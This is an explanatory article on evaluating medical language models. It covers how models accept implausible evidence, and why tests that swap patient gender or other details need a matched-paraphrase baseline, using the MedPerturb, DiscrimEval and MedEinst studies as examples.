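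Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one, Gemini 2.5 Flash first checked the text and flagged implausible claims. In the other, the model first answered from memory and then saw that answer next to the trials. Both remedies made the models notice problems more often and slightly raised their uncertainty, but the models still tended to accept the evidence. Mo and colleagues think a real solution would require changes in training.

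In ClashEval, by contrast, GPT-4o rejected a tenfold overdose. It had memorised a dose it could give instead, whereas no model has memorised a result for a trial of heroin as a breast cancer treatment. Models may be better at replacing a doubtful answer than at withholding one.

### Swaps that should change nothing

The invented words in MedCounterFact also work as a control. They replace the same parts of the text as the poisons, so if both have the same effect, the poisons' danger isn't the cause. Tests of a different kind of swap, one that should leave the answer unchanged, often lack such a control.

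A model may change its diagnosis when an experimenter changes "he" to "she" in a case where gender is medically irrelevant. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) argues that this does not by itself show bias, because the model might have changed its answer after any edit.

The test used 919 exam questions about patients and two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, GPT-5.2 paraphrased one sentence in each question without changing its meaning. The table shows how often each edit changed the models' answers.

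| Model | Flips after gender swap | Flips after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4% | 6.0% |

Swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller model's diagnosis in 15% of cases, but the last column gives little sign that gender matters more than wording. The larger model showed a small but statistically significant difference, though the paper's abstract mentions only the smaller model.

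Changing a patient's gender in a prompt also requires changing its words. An edit could replace the pronouns or alter a line that states the gender, and a model may react differently to each. The measured effect therefore combines the effect of gender with that of the particular words. The effect of wording can be large, since in the tests with false capitals, rewording the question alone moved some models from one answer to the other.

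A 15% flip rate is still a problem for patients even if gender doesn't cause the flips, because about one diagnosis in seven depends on details of wording. But a model that is unstable in general may need a different remedy from one that treats men and women differently.

### Testing a swap against a paraphrase

Yang and colleagues propose comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer instead of only counting flips. The test has five steps:

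1. Make the swap in every patient description, and record what share of the text it changed.
2. Have another model paraphrase each original description, changing about the same share of the text.
3. Record the probability of each answer for the original, the swapped version and the paraphrase.
4. For each patient, measure how far the swap moved the probabilities from the original, and how far the paraphrase did.
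5. Subtract the second distance from the first, and test whether the average difference is greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

One measure of distance is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* and *Q* are the probabilities before and after an edit, and *M* is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*)

where each sum runs over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model went from certainty in one answer to certainty in another.

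In this invented example, the question is whether a patient should visit a clinic, and the first three columns of figures give the probability of "yes".

| Patient | Original | Gender swapped | Paraphrased | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 80% | 0.091 | 0.014 | +0.077 |
| B | 85% | 80% | 55% | 0.003 | 0.080 | −0.077 |
| C | 60% | 40% | 45% | 0.029 | 0.016 | +0.013 |

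Only patient C's answer flips, and it flips after both edits, so the flip rate is one in three for each. The gender swap causes a large shift for patient A, but the paraphrase causes an equally large shift for patient B. Without the paraphrase for comparison, patient A's shift would look like evidence of bias. The average difference is +0.004, with a standard error of about 0.045, so these three patients provide no evidence that gender matters more than wording.

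The second step requires paraphrases that change about as much text as the swap does, because larger edits cause more flips. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed text from 5% to 60%, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavily rewritten paragraph would therefore make almost any model look unbiased.

### The MedPerturb data again

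In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) reported that gender and style influence models more than people. They swapped or removed the gender in patient descriptions, or added hesitant phrases such as "sort of" or colourful ones such as "wow". Four models and 36 medical students then answered yes or no to whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, and needed resources such as tests or a referral.

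Their evidence was *mutual information*, which measures how well the answer to one version predicts the answer to the other. It was usually higher for the students, so they concluded that the students' answers were more stable. But mutual information is low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer, however stable their answers are. Suppose a model recommends tests for 99 of 100 patients and never changes an answer after an edit. Its mutual information is 0.08 bits. A student who recommends tests for half the patients, and changes a quarter of those answers after an edit, equally often in each direction, scores 0.19 bits. The models in the study recommended extra resources almost every time, so part of the reported gap may come from the measure.

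Yang and colleagues reanalysed 100 of the descriptions with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, neither of which has extended reasoning. They compared each of four edits with a matched paraphrase, using three questions and five measures for each model, which gave 120 comparisons. Five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

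The colourful result is a little uncertain because those edits were so extensive that many paraphrases were shorter than intended. The gender edits were short, and 98% of their paraphrases matched the intended length.

A non-significant result from 100 descriptions doesn't show that gender had no effect. On two of the three questions, the gender swap changed the larger model's answers more than repeating the original prompt did, so it had some effect, though not one distinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make the baseline too high and hide small effects of gender.

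The reanalysis also leaves open whether people are more consistent than models, because the students never saw the paraphrases. Models could well be less consistent if they react to any rewording and students don't. But the reanalysis weakens the support for the explanation that the models were reacting to gender in particular.

### Equal flip rates, unequal treatment

The paraphrase comparison can miss a bias that always shifts answers in the same direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes the answers for five patients from "yes" to "no" and for five others from "no" to "yes", while changing men to women moves ten answers from "yes" to "no". The flip rates are equal, but only the gender edit disadvantages a group.

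Yang and colleagues address this with a regression that estimates both the direction and the size of an effect. They applied it to 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses, using two Qwen3 models with extended reasoning turned off. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models. But in Qwen3-32B, the swap flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did, because the model was usually too sure of its answer for a shift of that size to change it.

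They didn't use this regression on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios about decisions that affect people's lives. Changing a white person to a Black person in these scenarios raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, but none of the 14 demographic changes tested had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase. This comparison ignored the direction of the effects, so it can't rule out a consistent preference. Checking whether the paraphrases also shifted the answers in one direction on average would help settle this.

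### Swaps that should change the answer

The same paraphrase baseline applies when a swap should change the answer. As a check on their method, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% for the larger one. These rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than after a paraphrase, so nearly all of the flips came from the stated gender. Adding one year to the patient's age, which shouldn't affect the answer, changed answers hardly more often than a paraphrase did.

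Most prior reversals produce less clear-cut results. If a model changes 70 of 100 yes-or-no answers after a reversal but also changes 20 after a paraphrase, some of the 70 may be accidental rather than evidence that it follows the stated fact. With only two options, every accidental change from a correct original answer counts as a success.

Wording can also cause failures. *MedEinst* (2026) uses paired medical cases and counts how often a model misdiagnoses the altered case after diagnosing the control correctly. It reports high rates of this error for frontier models. Paraphrasing the control cases would show how many the same models misdiagnose when only the wording changes.

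For questions with open answers, the best baseline is the rate of one specific answer rather than the overall flip rate. In the spider test, an experimenter would paraphrase the eight-legged version and count how often the model answers 18. The model should almost never give that answer by accident, so even a modest rate of 18s after the swap would be good evidence that it used the stated six legs. Random changes also poorly explain a model that keeps answering 24, because they would make its answers vary.
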